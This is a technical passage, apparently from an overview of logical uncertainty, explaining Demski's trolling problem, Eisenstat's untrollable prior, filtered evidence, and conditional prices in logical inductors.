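The effect depends on what the troll leaves out. Suppose A and t are independent and each have probability 1/2. Learning A → t lowers P(A) to 1/3. If the mathematician then learns t, this rules out the case where both are false, and P(A) returns to 1/2. One reader of Demski's post suggested that a theorem-prover could keep the probabilities within a range by always following an implication from A with the matching implication from ¬A. Together, A → t and ¬A → t imply t. In general, though, learning t restores the original odds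 of A only if t was equally likely given A and given ¬A.

Conditioning on provability doesn't remove the problem. Write ◊A for ¬□¬A, the claim that PA does not refute A, and suppose its probability is strictly between 0 and 1. By a similar argument about separating theorems from refutable sentences, some theorem t has P(◊t | ◊A) at most 1/2. The troll shows a proof of A → t, and the mathematician conditions on □(A → t). If PA refuted t, it would then also refute A, so ◊A and □(A → t) together imply ◊t. Conditioning therefore rules out at least half of the probability of ◊A. It rules out none of the probability of ¬◊A, because if PA refutes A, it also proves A → t, so the odds of ◊A fall by at least half. GLS contains □¬A → ¬A, so A implies ◊A and P(A) cannot exceed P(◊A). Repeating the trick pushes both probabilities as low as the troll likes.

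Few mathematicians face an opponent of this kind. Demski mainly worried that they might troll themselves, because anyone searching for proofs must choose what to look at next, and an unlucky order could mislead them. He hoped for a GLS-coherent distribution that only a troll with more computing power could mislead, but thought this unlikely.

### Eisenstat's prior

In *An Untrollable Mathematician*, Demski presents a solution by Sam Eisenstat that keeps Bayesian updating. It uses a probability distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive chance of being drawn. Sentences are drawn from μ as in Demski's earlier construction, but the only ones rejected are those that a truth table shows to contradict the sentences already kept. P(A) is still the probability that A ever appears. Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the sequence as the order in which theorems are announced. If the fifth theorem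 announced is t, the reasoner conditions on "the fifth sentence in the sequence is t" rather than only on t.

This puts limits on what a troll can do. As long as the announcements leave both A and ¬A possible by a truth table, the next sentence drawn could be either of them. Therefore

μ(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ 1 − μ(¬A).

If μ gives A and ¬A a weight of 0.01 each, P(A) stays between 0.01 and 0.99 until the announcements settle A.

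Suppose the troll announces A → t₁, …, A → t₁₀, where μ also gives each of ¬t₁, …, ¬t₁₀ a weight of 0.01, and suppose no other sentences could settle A. The reasoner expects A to enter the sequence if A comes up before ¬A and all ten denials. This has a probability of 1/12, so P(A) is at least 1/12. With the independent probabilities of 1/2, ten such announcements reduced P(A) to 1/1,025. Further implications add more ways for A to fail, but they cannot reduce P(A) below 0.01, because the total weight of all sentences is only 1.

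The probabilities also converge, whatever the order of the announcements. For any sentence A that the announcements never settle and any small margin e, there is a finite set of sentences that contains A and ¬A and leaves a total weight below e × μ(A) outside it. If μ(A) and e are both 0.01, the outside weight must be below 0.0001. In repeated draws from μ, A then comes up before any outside sentence with a probability of more than 1 − e. Once A comes up, the sequence has settled it, either because it accepts A or because earlier draws from the finite set have ruled A out.

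Announcements can affect these draws only by excluding combinations of truth values for sentences in the finite set. A set of k sentences has at most 2ᵏ combinations, so the exclusions eventually stop. After that, a new theorem can change P(A) only through the outside sentences, whose influence is of order e. Since e can be arbitrarily small, P(A) converges. The limit depends on which sentences are eventually announced, not on their order. If they include every theorem of T, the limit is coherent with T.

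With Eisenstat's prior, a reasoner responds to proofs by Bayesian updating, but announcing a sentence is not equivalent to conditioning on its truth. Announcing A → B affects all later draws, as an axiom does, whereas conditioning on A → B only discards some completed sequences. Garrabrant's impossibility theorem about conditioning on arbitrary theories suggests that this difference is unavoidable, since one of the laws behind the theorem equates adding a sentence to a theory with conditioning on that sentence.

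A reader of Demski's illustrated version of the argument objected that the bounds protect very few sentences. The weights add up to 1, so fewer than 100 sentences can have a weight above 0.01. For any positive threshold, all but finitely many sentences have lower weights, and the bounds allow their probabilities to swing beyond it in both directions. One can choose μ to protect any finite set of important sentences, but mathematics has many infinite families, such as the instances of a single induction argument, in which no small group of members deserves special treatment. Convergence partly answers the objection, because even an unprotected sentence's probability can swing widely only finitely many times, but this doesn't help someone who needs an answer now.

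The prior also assumes that announcements always come from the same μ, apart from the rejected sentences. The reasoner therefore never learns that someone is choosing theorems to count against A. Even after a thousand such announcements, it still expects the next one to be an ordinary draw.

### Evidence that someone has selected

Another participant in the discussions at MIRI had suggested that trolling works because the mathematician ignores where the proofs come from. If a friend draws ten balls blindly from a pit and all are red, most of the balls in the pit are probably red, but the same ten are little evidence about the rest if the friend was looking for red ones. The Alignment Forum's entry on *filtered evidence* defines it as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. Such evidence can be very misleading but is still useful with care. The usual Bayesian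 advice is to condition on the speaker's choice to say X as well as on X itself.

Demski, in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), returns to this advice and argues that it runs into a mathematical difficulty related to trolling. One can derive a conflict of this kind from three assumptions about a listener who hears a speaker, Carol, announce one sentence after another:

- The listener's probabilities are computable and propositionally coherent, and they cover both mathematics and what Carol will say.
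- The listener is certain that Carol is honest, so that anything she announces is true.
- The listener gives positive probability to every consistent list that a program could produce as the complete list of Carol's announcements.

One such list contains all the theorems of PA in some fixed order. Let h be the probability that Carol follows it forever. The probability that her first n announcements follow the list decreases towards h as n grows, so for some n it is close enough to h that a listener who has heard those n announcements is at least 90% confident that Carol will never depart from the list. Every theorem of PA is on the list, and Carol is honest, so the listener must now give every theorem a probability of at least 0.9 and every refutable sentence at most 0.1. This is impossible, because the listener's probabilities are computable and no program can separate the theorems from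 the refutable sentences.

Any two of the assumptions seem harmless together, and each is compatible with the listener having a perfect model of Carol among its hypotheses. The difficulty is working out what that model implies. One reader suggested that updating perfectly on both X and Carol's having said X requires knowing why she said it, which in the worst case requires knowing everything she will ever say. Demski accepted this as a reasonable summary.

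Weaker trust in Carol does not help much. If the listener thinks that each sentence on the list is at least 90% likely to be true given that Carol follows the list, theorems still end up with a probability of at least 0.81 and refutable sentences with at most 0.19. Eisenstat's prior avoids the conflict by violating the third assumption. It treats announcements as random draws, so it gives probability zero to every particular infinite list, including the list of all theorems. As a result, the reasoner cannot learn that the speaker is following a rule. For a reasoner with limited computing power, it seems better to drop the requirement that every update be exactly Bayesian.

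### Endorsing later beliefs and later plans

The reflective-consistency argument was supposed to rule this out. Demski later withdrew it, for two reasons.

One problem is that a GLS-coherent distribution, though certain that □A implies A, can assign positive probability to a future in which the reasoner has a proof of A but □A is false. The reasoner therefore needs a special link between its theorem-prover and its beliefs, which the "naturalistic" update was meant to avoid. Once it has such a link, it may not need GLS.

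The other reason is that Demski had confused two kinds of endorsement. A reasoner endorses its later beliefs if they will equal its present probabilities conditional on whatever it learns. It endorses its later plans if it now expects that the plans its later self prefers will be the best ones. He had assumed that a reasoner that endorses its later plans must also endorse its later beliefs.

Suppose that a proof of B will arrive tomorrow, and that your current probability for A given that proof is 0.5. After seeing the proof, you will have time for further calculation. You cannot predict the result today, but you think it is equally likely to leave you with a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 for A. If you knew which it would be, you would adopt that probability today. This attitude is consistent, since the average of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.5. You would be happy to leave any decision that depends on A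 to your later self, even though your later probability is certain to differ from the 0.5 that conditioning on the proof would give.

In general, endorsing the later plans only requires the following kind of deference:

P(A given that my later probabilities are f, where f(A) = p) = p.

If a reasoner also knows exactly how it will respond to each proof, deference implies that its response is Bayesian. A reasoner with limited computing power normally doesn't know this, because its later calculations can be too complicated for it to carry out now. Demski concluded that reflective consistency does not require Bayesian updating on proofs, which had caused the problems.

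### Logical inductors and conditional prices

The theorems in a logical inductor's deductive process affect its prices only through the traders; the inductor does not condition on them. The prices converge whatever order the theorems are listed in, because if the price of A kept swinging, a trader could exploit the market by repeatedly buying one share of A at a low price and selling it at a high one. If a troll controlled the order of the proofs and used it to cause these swings, the trader would profit from each one. However, logical induction does not guarantee that different orders lead to the same limit for an undecidable sentence, whereas Eisenstat's prior does.

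One can still condition a logical inductor on a sentence. On day n, the conditional price of A given B is Pₙ(A ∧ B)/Pₙ(B), capped at 1. The cap is necessary because early prices can be badly incoherent. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a market whose prices do not yet follow the rules for "and", with A ∧ B at 0.12 and B at 0.01, which would make the conditional probability 1,200%. If Pₙ(B) is zero, they set the conditional price to 1.

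They prove that if B is consistent with T, the conditional prices form a logical inductor for T together with B. The idea is to turn a bet at conditional prices into bets at the original ones. Suppose A ∧ B costs 30 cents and B costs 50 cents, so that the conditional price of A is 0.6. A trader in the conditional market buys a share of A for 60 cents. A second trader, in the original market, can buy one share of A ∧ B for 30 cents and sell 0.6 shares of B for 30 cents, at no net cost:

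| World | Trader at conditional prices | Trader at original prices |
|---|---|---|
| A and B true | +$0.40 | +$0.40 |
| Only B true | −$0.60 | −$0.60 |
| B false | Excluded | $0 |

If the trader in the conditional market could make unlimited profits at limited risk, so could the second trader, and the original market would not be a logical inductor. The construction fails when the price of B is too close to zero, but this happens on only finitely many days, because a logical inductor is non-dogmatic and B is consistent with T. Changing the prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether a market is a logical inductor.

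The result extends to infinitely many sentences. If B₁, B₂, … is an efficiently computable sequence of sentences jointly consistent with T, a logical inductor conditioned on the first n of them on day n is still a logical inductor. In this way, an inductor that starts with no axioms of arithmetic can become an inductor for PA.

This makes the two-update problem much less serious. To accept B as a new axiom, one can either condition an existing inductor on B or rerun the algorithm with B in the deductive process. The two methods may give different prices on a given day, but both produce logical inductors for the enlarged theory, so they have the same guarantees.

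The extended result also covers the troll's method, in which a program feeds the market one theorem of the form A → t after another and the reasoner uses the conditional prices. If the program needs a long time to choose each theorem, it can announce trivial truths in the meantime, which keeps the sequence efficiently computable. The conditional prices still form a logical inductor for T, so the price of A converges and the troll cannot keep it swinging forever. The trolling theorem applies to a fixed distribution, under which t remains doubtful until someone announces it. A logical inductor keeps learning during the announcements, and its price for each t rises towards 1 whether or not the troll ever mentions t. As with the inductor's other guarantees, there is no useful bound on how long this takes, and a troll may still distort the price of A considerably in the meantime.
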